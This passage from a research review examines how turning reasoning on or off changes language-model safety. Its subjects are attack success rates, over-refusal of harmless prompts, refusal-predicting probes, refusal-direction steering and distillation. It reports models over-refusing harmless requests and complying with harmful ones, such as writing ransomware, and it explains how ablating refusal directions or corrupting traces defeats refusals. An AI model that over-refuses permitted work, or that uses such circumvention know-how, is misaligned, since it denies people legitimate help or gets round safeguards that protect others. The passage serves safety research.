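Turning thinking on raises Qwen3-32B's attack success rate from 7.03% to 21.88% on the combined measure, which scores both the reasoning trace and the answer. When only the answer is scored, the rate with thinking on is 13.30%, and the gap falls from about 15 points to about 6. Scoring the trace therefore accounts for more than half of the original gap, as it does for the other two Qwen3 models. All three still gave more harmful answers with thinking on than off.

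Subtracting the columns also shows that about half of Qwen3-32B's harmful traces led to an acceptable answer. In 5% of all responses, the answer was harmful although the trace was not.

Whether a harmful trace should count against a model depends on who can read it. Anyone running an open model can read the trace, so any dangerous instructions in it have already leaked. But a study of what happens when the trace disappears should compare only the final answers. If GPT-4.1 was given the traces when it scored the tests by Yan and colleagues, that could explain part of their 26-point gap on HarmBench. It can't explain the gaps that Latif and colleagues found, because those were measured on answers alone.

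GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was instead safer with thinking on. Its attack success rate was 14.92% with thinking off and 12.31% with thinking on, even when harmful reasoning traces were counted. When only the answers were judged, the rate with thinking on was 9.12%. Evidently, a model with both modes isn't necessarily less safe with thinking on.

### Where SafeRBench disagrees

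In *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whether thinking makes a model safer depends on the model's size. The benchmark has 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across low, medium and high levels of risk. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 3 for potential harm and again for how usable they were in practice, and the researchers identified refusals using a list of stock phrases. Thinking made Qwen3-0.6B riskier, mid-sized models safer on all three measures, and the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to a tendency to help with everything, since it often treated malicious requests as having a legitimate experimental or theoretical purpose.

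The studies agree about the smallest model. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gaps Latif and colleagues found are so small that different prompts could plausibly reverse them. The results for Qwen3-32B are harder to explain. With thinking on, it had the second-lowest answer risk of the 19 models in SafeRBench, 4.3 out of 100, yet Yan and colleagues rated 30% of its HarmBench responses as misaligned.

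The use of an average instead of a threshold can't explain this difference. If 30% of the answers in SafeRBench had received even the lowest nonzero risk rating, the average would have been about 10 or more. The prompts, the judges' standards or both must differ substantially. A third of the SafeRBench queries are low-risk, which probably explains part of the difference. Thinking often seems to make Qwen3 somewhat less safe, but the size of the effect varies too much between tests to treat it as a fixed property of the model.

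All these on/off comparisons also use only harmful requests. Qwen3 may refuse more with thinking off because it refuses more requests of every kind, in which case it might be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Even so, the results help with the missing "before" row for gpt-oss. One of the invented examples for gpt-oss assumed a model that, before any safety training, was much less safe when it reasoned. Qwen3-32B shows that such a model can exist. Suppose someone gave it deliberative alignment and it then responded safely to 98% of HarmBench requests in both modes. Compared with the rates that Yan and colleagues measured, the gain would be about 28 points with thinking on and 2.5 points with it off, for a persistence ratio of 9%. The direct answers would be as safe as the reasoned ones, but the low ratio would make it look as if the training had failed to carry over.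 The ratio would be low because the training had mostly repaired a weakness that appeared only when the model reasoned.

### Eighteen models and five pairs

*When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), also measures refusals of harmless requests. It covers 18 models. Ten of them form five pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same developer. In each of three runs, the models received 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the reasoning model's figure first in each column.

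| Pair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Safety calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | 71 / 54 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | 74 / 72 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | 47 / 83 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | 43 / 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 52 / 65 |

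With this many prompts, the study can reliably detect differences in calibration of about 14 points or more. By that standard, the reasoning model is better calibrated in the DeepSeek pair, worse in the o4-mini and Qwen3 pairs, and not clearly different in the other two.

These differences can't be attributed to reasoning alone. QwQ has fewer than half as many parameters as the model it is compared with, the Gemini models belong to different generations, and OpenAI sells o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini as separate models. The manuscript calls the Qwen3 pair its strongest comparison, on the grounds that the two share a base model "with a thinking toggle". If they were one model in two modes, the pair would be the only same-weights comparison here that also measures over-refusal.

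The manuscript lists "Thinking" and "Instruct" as separate models, and they are almost certainly two checkpoints, meaning separately saved sets of weights. The original Qwen3 models switch modes within a single model, according to Qwen's documentation. But in July 2025 Alibaba announced that it would abandon this design and train "the Instruct and Thinking models separately", as quoted in ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) lists different release dates for the two 235-billion-parameter models, 21 July for Instruct and 25 July for Thinking, and notes that the Instruct model is exclusively non-reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a smaller Thinking model from the same generation has no switch either. The 22-point difference in calibration therefore includes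 the effect of any differences in how Alibaba trained the two models.

Comparing the two models still shows how a reasoning model can go wrong. Qwen3 Thinking refused fewer harmful prompts than Instruct and more harmless ones, so it made more errors of both kinds. Only Instruct made the right decision in 103 cases, compared with about 37 where only Thinking did. In 79% of those 103 cases, the Thinking model's trace included explicit deliberation about whether to comply. For example, the model provided a ransomware script after deliberating about the harm, and it refused to answer a harmless question about entering a restricted building.

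The manuscript sorted 2,844 traces from all the reasoning models by how they handled the decision. When a trace treated the decision as a real dilemma, the outcome was right for 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of harmless ones. When a trace assessed the request but treated the answer as obvious, the outcome was right for 61% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones, so a brief assessment seems to favor compliance. The type of trace doesn't fully explain a model's calibration, though, because Qwen3 Thinking deliberated more often than DeepSeek R1 but was far less well calibrated.

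The difference between the Qwen3 models may matter less in everyday use. On 25 harmless queries from real ChatGPT users and 25 HarmBench prompts, Thinking scored 92 for calibration and Instruct scored 88. The sample is very small, but the result is consistent with *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, in which turning reasoning on or off barely changed how often two Qwen3 models declined ordinary requests.

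### Asking a model not to reason

The same manuscript also reports an attempt to stop its models from reasoning without changing their weights. Seven reasoning models received a system prompt telling them to answer directly without step-by-step reasoning, but five of them, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Thinking, still wrote a reasoning trace. For operators, a written instruction is therefore a much weaker control than a switch that fills in an empty reasoning block.

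Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied. o4-mini's calibration fell from 45 to 22, and Gemini's from 54 to 52. The manuscript tentatively concludes that o4-mini depends on its reasoning to judge requests, whereas Gemini's safety behavior is in its weights. The o4-mini result would be especially relevant here because OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for the series of models that includes o4-mini.

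But calibration also fell in the five models that kept reasoning. It fell by 2 points for QwQ and by 17 to 31 points for the other four, with GPT-5 Nano losing the most. The instruction seems to change how models treat requests even when it fails to stop the reasoning. o4-mini's 23-point drop is within that range, so it is weak evidence that the missing trace was responsible. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's full trace, which makes it hard to confirm that the model stopped reasoning. The result comes from a single run.

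### The test that is still missing

A decisive experiment would run the four-cell test (reasoning on and off, before and after safety training) on a switchable model that learns safety only through reasoning traces. *SafeChain* (Jiang et al., February 2025), a study of safety in models with long reasoning traces, included a no-reasoning condition called ZeroThink, alongside LessThink and MoreThink. Running ZeroThink at both stages would provide the reasoning-off results.

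The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) comes closest in form. Qwen3Guard is Alibaba's family of safety classifiers. Its developers also used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-4B safer, then evaluated the model with thinking on and off. To build the training set, they had Qwen3-4B answer each harmful prompt eight times and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, since these offer nothing to learn from. That left 13,700 samples with thinking on and 6,700 with it off.

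Those 6,700 samples trained the direct answers as well, so an improvement with thinking off could come entirely from them and wouldn't show whether lessons from the traces carry over. Training both modes is still sensible for a developer who only wants a safe model. If both sets of samples started from the same prompts, the imbalance between them means that Qwen3-4B gave a mixture of safe and unsafe responses about twice as often when it reasoned, so its decisions were less consistent with a trace than without one.

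*ThinkSafe* (2026) trains models on safety traces they wrote themselves, which is better suited to this question. The training improves safety across the Qwen3 family while largely preserving reasoning ability. It need not remove the thinking switch, so running the finished models with thinking off would take little extra work.

Latif and colleagues also trained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, to be safer. During training, they instructed it through a system prompt to assess each request in its reasoning trace, refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. They removed that prompt for the final test, much as OpenAI deletes the specification from its training records in deliberative alignment. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9% after training on only 30 different prompts. But the model reasoned throughout the test, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement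 persists without reasoning. It also covers only harmful requests, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need a proper measure of over-refusal.

None of the studies described here is known to fill all four cells for a model that learned safety only through reasoning. Researchers have published a lot of work on safety training Qwen3, so such a test may well exist. But a result from Qwen3 might not apply to gpt-oss. Alibaba trained Qwen3 separately to answer directly, and safety training on reasoning traces could leave that mode largely unchanged. OpenAI's published recipe includes no such separate training, so gpt-oss's direct answers may depend more on what carries over from its reasoning.

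## Whether a refusal is decided before the reasoning or in it

Running a model with reasoning on and then off shows how much its behavior changes, but not why. Researchers have also looked inside reasoning models to find when a refusal is decided. If it is decided by the time the model finishes reading the request, removing the reasoning trace should change little. If it is decided while the model writes the trace, a direct answer has to depend on some other mechanism, which the safety training may not have changed.

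The argument relies on these models processing text from left to right, so later tokens cannot change what the model computed for earlier ones. When an operator turns off Qwen3's thinking in the chat template, the empty reasoning block comes after the request. The model therefore has the same activations (the internal numbers that represent the text) for the request whether thinking is on or off, and a direct answer can draw on any refusal signal in them.

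A model might use an early signal of refusal differently when it answers without reasoning. The signal might also only predict a refusal that the reasoning then causes. If either is true, the signal is not good evidence that the safety behavior persists without reasoning.

### Reading the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues looked for such a signal in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. Each model answered 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labeled it as one. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's last-layer activations at the first token of each reasoning trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe only on prompts left out of its training.

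The usual score for such a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. Their yes-or-no predictions were correct 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances.

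The model's first word revealed very little about whether it would refuse. A second probe, trained only on that word, scored about 0.5 for three of the models and 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers also trained probes at 20 positions across the request. The signal was weak for most of the request and rose sharply near the end, before the model had written anything.

Some of this signal may reflect the type of prompt rather than a decision about it. gpt-oss-20b refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one dataset, OR-Bench, and 3% of those from another, CoCoNot. A probe that had only learned to tell these two datasets apart would therefore predict many of the outcomes. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the request text would show how much the activations add. The first-word control can't show this, because that word is part of the trace.

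### Cutting the trace short

To find out when the outcome stops varying, Ri and colleagues used their truncated traces, eight per prompt, with eight answers sampled after each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight answers that follow one cut trace, then

continuation variance = the average of 4q(1 − q) over the traces

If seven of the eight answers are refusals, q is 0.875 and 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 is about 0.44. Eight refusals out of eight give 0, and an even split gives 1. A model that flipped a fair coin for every answer would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips often split unevenly.

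All four models scored below 0.2 when only the first fifth of the trace was kept, and their scores fell further as more of the trace was kept. Ri and colleagues conclude that the model mostly follows a course it set early.

An average of 0.2 could mean that nearly every cut trace leads to the same outcome about 95% of the time. It could also mean that 77% of the cut traces settle the outcome completely and the other 23% leave it equally likely to go either way, in which case a substantial minority of requests would still be undecided after a fifth of the reasoning.

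The measure also can't show that the model had decided before it started to reason. A fifth of a long trace may contain several sentences, and the model could decide there. The formula compares only answers that follow the same cut trace, so a prompt's continuation variance would be zero even if four of its traces always led to refusal and four always led to compliance.

### Turning the thinking off

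The same researchers also tested persistence directly by removing the trace entirely. They sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labeled the prompt by the majority behavior in each set. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

No model handled both harmful and harmless prompts better when it reasoned. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied with both more often, while gpt-oss-20b refused both more often. Li and colleagues' experiment with skipped reasoning did not measure over-refusal, but these results do for gpt-oss-20b. The trace protects gpt-oss-20b against some harmful requests, but part of what disappears without the trace is a general tendency to refuse.

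At the upper end of the range, a model can keep most of its decisions and still become much less safe. For example, if a model refuses 74% of harmful prompts when it reasons, and 15% of all the prompts change from refusal to compliance when it doesn't, its attack success rate rises from 26% to 41%. These figures are invented, but 74% is close to gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate on these prompts.

The researchers also made the models reason for longer by blocking the token that ends the trace, but both error rates stayed about the same.

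### Changes of stance within a trace

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation, with an argument for helping followed by an argument against. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts in stance affect the final answer. Three language models labeled every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Wherever the stance changed, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after the change and sampled 100 final answers from each version.

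Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a change of stance, and 71% to 92% of those changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters of the changes happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the model wrote the counterargument after its answer was largely settled.

The remaining changes of stance did affect the answers, and 87% to 98% of them moved the answers in the direction the text implied. gpt-oss-20b's traces contained only 0.32 changes of stance on average, compared with 1.20 for Qwen3-8B, but 28% of them had a significant effect, compared with about 8% for Qwen3-8B, so a written change of stance is more likely to be a real decision in gpt-oss-20b.

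### Five traces for the same prompt

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, uses a design that can detect what continuation variance misses. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks, then added 500 borderline prompts for this experiment because gpt-oss-20b refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge that saw only the final answers scored them from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

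The researchers then compared how much the scores varied among all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that followed the same trace. The table gives the average standard deviation in each case. DeepSeek trained the first two models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers after one trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
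| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed removed much of the variation in every model's answers, including 93% of it in gpt-oss-20b. Sample size may explain part of the smaller reductions, since five answers tend to vary less than 25, especially when unusual answers are rare. That effect is too small to explain the reduction in gpt-oss-20b.

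gpt-oss-20b also had the least variation to begin with. If every score were either 0 or 1, an average of 0.045 is what one would see if about one prompt in eleven were a coin flip and the model treated all the others the same way every time. For most prompts, then, the choice of trace made no difference, but for a small group it made almost all the difference. One prompt in that group asked for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Two of gpt-oss-20b's five traces led it to write the post and three led it to refuse, with almost no variation among the answers that followed any one trace.

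For some of these uncertain prompts, the researchers resampled from successively longer openings of the trace to see when the outcome became fixed. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence could be enough to fix it. One prompt asked for a hoax website that would cause panic. When the trace opened with the model taking on the task as its own ("I need to create..."), the average score was 0.60 or 0.77, depending on the wording. When it opened by describing what the user was asking for, the score was 0. The other DeepSeek student, given the same sentences, scored 1 after the first kind of opening and 0 after the second.

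In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome developed more gradually over the trace. The researchers suggest that distillation may explain the contrast, because a student model learns to imitate the form of deliberation without learning from reward which reasoning works. But gpt-oss-20b is more than twice as large as the students, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

These results show that the text of the trace influences the answer, but not that the reasoning improves it. A finished trace usually states its conclusion, so answers naturally agree after the model has written that it must refuse. In the hoax example, an accident of phrasing decided the answer.

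### How both findings can be true

The two studies explain different parts of the variation in refusals. The probe predicts which prompts a model will refuse, and it can do so before the reasoning starts. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured why a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, and found that the outcome depends on the reasoning. This difference explains why the findings seem to disagree even though both studies include Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

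An invented example with 100 prompts shows how much these can differ. The model always refuses 30 of them and always complies with another 30, whatever it writes in the trace. For each of the remaining 40, half of the possible traces lead firmly to refusal and half to compliance. A probe can identify which of these three groups a prompt belongs to from the request, but it detects nothing else.

One answer per prompt gives about 50 refusals and 50 compliances, or 2,500 pairs of one refusal and one compliance. The probe ranks 2,100 pairs correctly and ties on the other 400. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2,100 + 200) ÷ 2,500, or 0.92. The probe also predicts 80% of the outcomes correctly. Both figures fall within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report. Continuation variance would be zero once each trace had settled on refusing or complying, yet the trace would still determine the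 outcome for 40 of the 100 prompts.

The real share is probably smaller for gpt-oss-20b, where the rough estimate from the standard deviations was one prompt in eleven. But that estimate comes mostly from standard benchmarks, and Ri and colleagues chose harmful prompts that models find difficult. Nobody has published the same breakdown for those prompts.

Whether a model decides to refuse before it reasons probably depends on how hard the request is to judge. Ri and colleagues point to two studies of ordinary reasoning tasks in which a model's early activations predicted its final answer well on easy questions but much less well on hard ones. If refusals follow the same pattern, a model decides whether to refuse a plain request as it reads it, but needs to reason about a borderline or disguised one. Its decisions on plain requests would then stay the same without the reasoning. On borderline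 or disguised requests, a model answering directly could refuse or comply, and the probe results give no reason to expect its answer to match what it would have decided after reasoning.

This also limits what we can conclude about safety training from a high share of unchanged labels, because much of the gain from training may come on the prompts where the reasoning trace matters most.

### Signals that predict a refusal and signals that cause one

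A model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical language models, translated a model's internal activity into text as it read each request. Concern about safety appeared in the text for 11 of the 14 requests that the model refused and none of 20 harmless ones, but also for all six harmful requests that it complied with. The samples are very small, but they show that an early sign of concern need not be a decision to refuse. COAI's *How Models Say No* (2026) found a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, where a signal that separates harmful from harmless content is clear by layer 7 of 24, well before the model commits to refusing or complying.

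To test whether a signal causes refusals, researchers change it and see whether the refusals change. They typically average a model's activations over requests that it refuses, subtract the average over requests that it answers, and call the difference a refusal direction. Adding or removing this direction while the model runs is called steering. In ordinary chat models, removing a single direction often disables refusal.

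Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another, not very similar, from the tokens of the reasoning trace. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, removing either direction made the models comply much more often. In gpt-oss-20b, the average compliance score rose to 0.56 without the end-of-prompt direction and to 0.52 without the trace direction. The early signal therefore seems to influence refusal as well as predict it. But the researchers removed each direction at every token, including those in the trace, so the experiment doesn't show when the signal has its effect. Removing the directions also damaged the models. Without its end-of-prompt direction, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 40% of its traces.

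The clearest warning against equating prediction with causation comes from gpt-oss-120b. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separated three directions in the model's activations:

- **Harmfulness.** This direction tracks how harmful a request seems before the model deliberates. Steering along it changed the model's behavior smoothly, but strong steering reduced its general ability.
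- **Refusal.** This direction separated refusals from compliances best, so it would make the best probe. As a control it worked badly, because steering along it sent the model into endless deliberation.
- **Mismatch.** This direction reflects whether the prompt and the trace fit together. Steering one way made the model comply at once, and steering the other way made it doubt its own reasoning and go around in loops.

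On some harmful prompts, the model still refused when the researchers used either mismatch steering or a harmless-looking reasoning trace they had written for it, but it complied when they used both. They interpret refusal in models trained with deliberative alignment as an interaction between a quick impression of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that governs whether the reasoning can override the impression.

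If that account is right, the quick impression remains when the trace is gone, which would explain why gpt-oss-120b can refuse plain requests without reasoning. It would also explain why the model becomes easier to manipulate, since no written reasoning backs up the impression. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found support for the second point in a much smaller distilled model. They steered the model toward compliance on requests it normally refuses. The steering worked less often with the original trace in place than with it removed, and it worked best when the model wrote a new trace during the steering. The trace seems to reinforce a refusal that the model has already begun to form, unless an attacker can also corrupt the trace.

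In some models, starting a reasoning trace weakens the refusal signal. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled students with ordinary chat models from the same families. The refusal signal was similar in both groups while the models read a harmful request, but in the students it dropped sharply at the first token they wrote, usually "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the trace to begin with a safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut the attack success rate from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter student and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion one. Because the information needed to refuse was present before the trace began, these models may well be safer when they answer directly.

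### What training on safety reasoning changes

If safety training changes the model's initial leaning, the change should also appear when the model answers without reasoning. If training instead teaches the model to reach better decisions in its reasoning trace, the change could disappear when there is no trace. Ri and colleagues looked for signs of both by repeating their measurements on models after several kinds of safety training.

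The results depended on which model wrote the training traces. ThinkSafe and STAIR train a model on its own traces. After this training, the first-token probe worked as well as before, and the model's traces contained fewer changes of stance, including fewer that affected the answer. STAR-1 and a related method, SafeKey, use traces from another model. They lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average and mostly preserved the changes of stance that affected the answer.

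ThinkSafe's effect on Qwen3-8B is consistent with a change in the model's initial leaning. The model became far more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, and it deliberated less. Kim and Kumar (2026) warn of the same problem in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, where they say reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already determined. If the leaning did change, it should persist when the model answers directly, and so should the extra refusals of harmless requests. This is still a prediction, because the published error rates for the trained models come from runs with thinking on.

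OpenAI's recipe resembles ThinkSafe in that the model writes its own training traces while it can see the specification, so the recipe may also leave the early signal intact. But OpenAI follows the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers, and gpt-oss-20b's few changes of stance matter more often than those of the other models. The recipe might strengthen both the initial leaning and the model's use of the trace.

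Ri and colleagues conclude that none of the nine defenses they tested improves the balance between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones. Their standard is strict because it requires both error rates to fall, and Qwen3-8B initially refused only 6% of harmless prompts, which left little room for improvement. Some of the training did improve safety calibration. RAPO, which rewards a model for matching the depth of its safety analysis to the risk of the request, raised Qwen3-8B's calibration from 7 to 30 points and Olmo-3-7B-Think's from 8 to 32. But it lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 29 to −12, meaning that the model refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

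Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, isolated the effect of the reasoning text more cleanly. They fine-tuned three base models on the same prompts, once with plain responses and once with reasoning in front of each safety decision. Adding the reasoning reduced both error rates in all three:

| Model | Attack success rate, plain → with reasoning | Over-refusal rate, plain → with reasoning |
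|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% → 6.7% | 59.6% → 42.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% → 7.9% | 36.0% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% → 4.3% | 62.4% → 24.0% |

The harmful prompts behind these figures come from StrongREJECT. On the harder WildJailbreak prompts, which make up most of the harmful set that Ri and colleagues used, adding the reasoning changed the attack success rate by less than 6 points in every model. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the over-refusal figures may leave out refusals worded differently.

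Training with reasoning also changed how the models process a request internally. In each model, the resulting refusal direction differed more from those of the other versions than those did from one another. In Llama and Qwen3, it grew steadily stronger from layer to layer, whereas after plain fine-tuning it peaked in the middle layers. This suggests that training on written reasoning affects the computation that a direct answer would use, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether it makes direct answers safer. The growth across layers is not evidence that the model decides gradually over the reasoning trace, because the layers all belong to a single forward pass.

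Developers can also train a model to decide whether to refuse before it reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, observed that DeepSeek's distilled students were much safer with reasoning off than on. They recorded which requests a safe model refused and trained a small classifier to predict those decisions. The safe model could be the same student with its reasoning off. They then fine-tuned the reasoning model so that its activations on the request, before any reasoning, matched the classifier's prediction. The model also learned to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason only about the rest. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate fell from 66.0% to 5.4% in the 7-billion-parameter student and from 26.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-8B.

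A refusal that the model makes this way does not require a reasoning trace, so it should persist when an operator turns reasoning off. The method also withstood several standard jailbreaks. It is likely to be weaker against requests whose harm becomes clear only after some reasoning, such as the fragmented requests that gpt-oss-20b often recognized as harmful only after a long trace.

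## Safety reasoning passed from teacher models to students

Developers can also use distillation to get a safe model that answers immediately. What the student model learns depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer trains it on.

### Two kinds of distillation

In trace distillation, each training record contains a request, the teacher's reasoning trace and the teacher's answer. The student learns to write its own traces, so it becomes a reasoning model too. DeepSeek trained its distilled models this way. In answer distillation, the developer deletes the traces, so the student learns to answer without reasoning first.

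People often use "distillation" both for training a student to write reasoning traces and for training it to answer without them. This leads to the mistaken inference that a student trained to write traces is less safe than its teacher because it doesn't reason, when in fact it still does.

A teacher's reasoning can influence a student that never sees it. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller would harm a small child. The teacher infers that the user is probably a worried parent, then gives the safe limit and explains when to call a poison line. The student is trained only on the question and that answer. From thousands of such pairs, it can learn which features of a request go with which kind of reply, but it has to recognize those features without writing out any reasoning. This should work for requests that resemble the training examples, but less well for requests that the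 teacher needed several steps to interpret.

### Reasoning that shapes only the training answers

Anthropic used a form of answer distillation in 2022, before reasoning models existed. The first stage of its Constitutional AI method, critique and revision, works like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, and often complies.
2. Researchers give the model a principle from a written list and ask it to explain what is harmful about its answer.
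3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harm. They can repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with different principles.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques stay out of the training data.

The resulting model answered without reasoning first, and it was less harmful than the helpful-only model that had written the first drafts. So reasoning used to prepare training data can improve a model's direct answers.

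It is less clear whether the written reasoning mattered. Anthropic also had models revise their answers without writing a critique first. Writing a critique made revisions less harmful in small models but made very little difference in large ones. The large models could apparently fix a bad answer when asked, without first explaining what was wrong with it.

### Answers alone against traces plus answers

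A researcher could test whether training on reasoning traces improves direct answers by training two copies of a model on the same requests and answers, adding the traces for only one copy, and running both without reasoning. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) came close to this test with guard classifiers, which label requests and responses as harmful or harmless so that another system can block the harmful ones.

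One copy of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on labels alone. Another was trained with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 added to a random half of the examples and only labels on the other half. A marker at the start of each example indicated whether to use reasoning, so this copy could run with reasoning on or off. The table gives F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed harm and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. DynaGuardrail and CoSA test whether a classifier can apply a safety policy that it did not see in training.

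| Training, and mode when tested | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, reasoning off | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Half with traces, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Half with traces, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

On the standard benchmarks, adding reasoning traces to the training data raised the score by 0.015 with reasoning off and by 0.014 with it on, so the full benefit remained when the model gave its verdict directly. The copy trained with traces gave better direct verdicts even though it had seen only half as many plain labels as the other copy.

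The result was different on CoSA, where some policies contradict what the classifier learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. The traces raised the CoSA score by 0.014 with reasoning off and by 0.047 with it on, so the gain without reasoning was only about 30% as large. A classifier can learn a fixed set of rules well enough to apply them without reasoning, but it does better on an unfamiliar rule if it can write out how the content compares with the rule.

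All these differences are small. The standard deviation on the standard benchmarks is typically below 0.005, but it comes from running the same trained models several times. Training the models again might shift the scores by more.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found no benefit from traces in a similar experiment. Na trained a smaller Llama model on 127,465 examples, once with traces and once with labels alone. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on a 100-point F1 scale. Each version answered in the format it had learned, so the one trained on traces also wrote them during the test. When Na sampled new traces for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Na points out that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and the CoSA scores fit that explanation.

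Training can also improve a model's performance in one mode and worsen it in the other. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), fine-tuning a safety classifier raised its accuracy by 2.9% with reasoning on and lowered it by 3.1% with reasoning off. The pattern reversed on a stricter measure, the share of harmful content the classifier catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of harmless content. That share fell by 15.7% with reasoning on and rose by 8.2% with it off. A developer who sees an improvement in one mode therefore can't assume that the other has improved.

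Classifiers are an imperfect stand-in for chat models because they only produce a label, while a chat model writes a whole reply that an attacker can try to steer at any point.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compares training on reasoning traces plus answers with training on answers alone, in models that write full answers. The models had to decide when to decline a question because the evidence conflicts, which is a different problem from refusing harmful requests. Including the traces improved the F1 score for refusals by about 14 points in both models. Models trained on traces normally write them when tested too, so the improvement may depend on the written trace.

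A developer can also put some of the reasoning into the answer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples that contain only a statement of refusal, only the reasons for refusing, or both. Models trained on the reasons alone wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models whose examples contained the refusal statement. Answer distillation would keep these reasons, since they are part of the reply. But a model that opens its reply with reasons still writes out some reasoning before it decides, so this is only partly a case of safety without a reasoning trace.

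### Refusals with the reasoning removed

*ThinkSafe* trains a model on safety traces that the model wrote itself. In one experiment, the researchers removed the traces from the refusals in the training data but kept them in the answers to harmless prompts.

The table shows the effect on the paper's safety average. This average is the mean of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

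| Model | Before training | Refusals with traces | Refusals without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |

In the 7-billion-parameter student, the whole improvement disappeared when the refusals had no traces. The 8-billion-parameter student kept about a quarter of it. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, was slightly safer without the traces.

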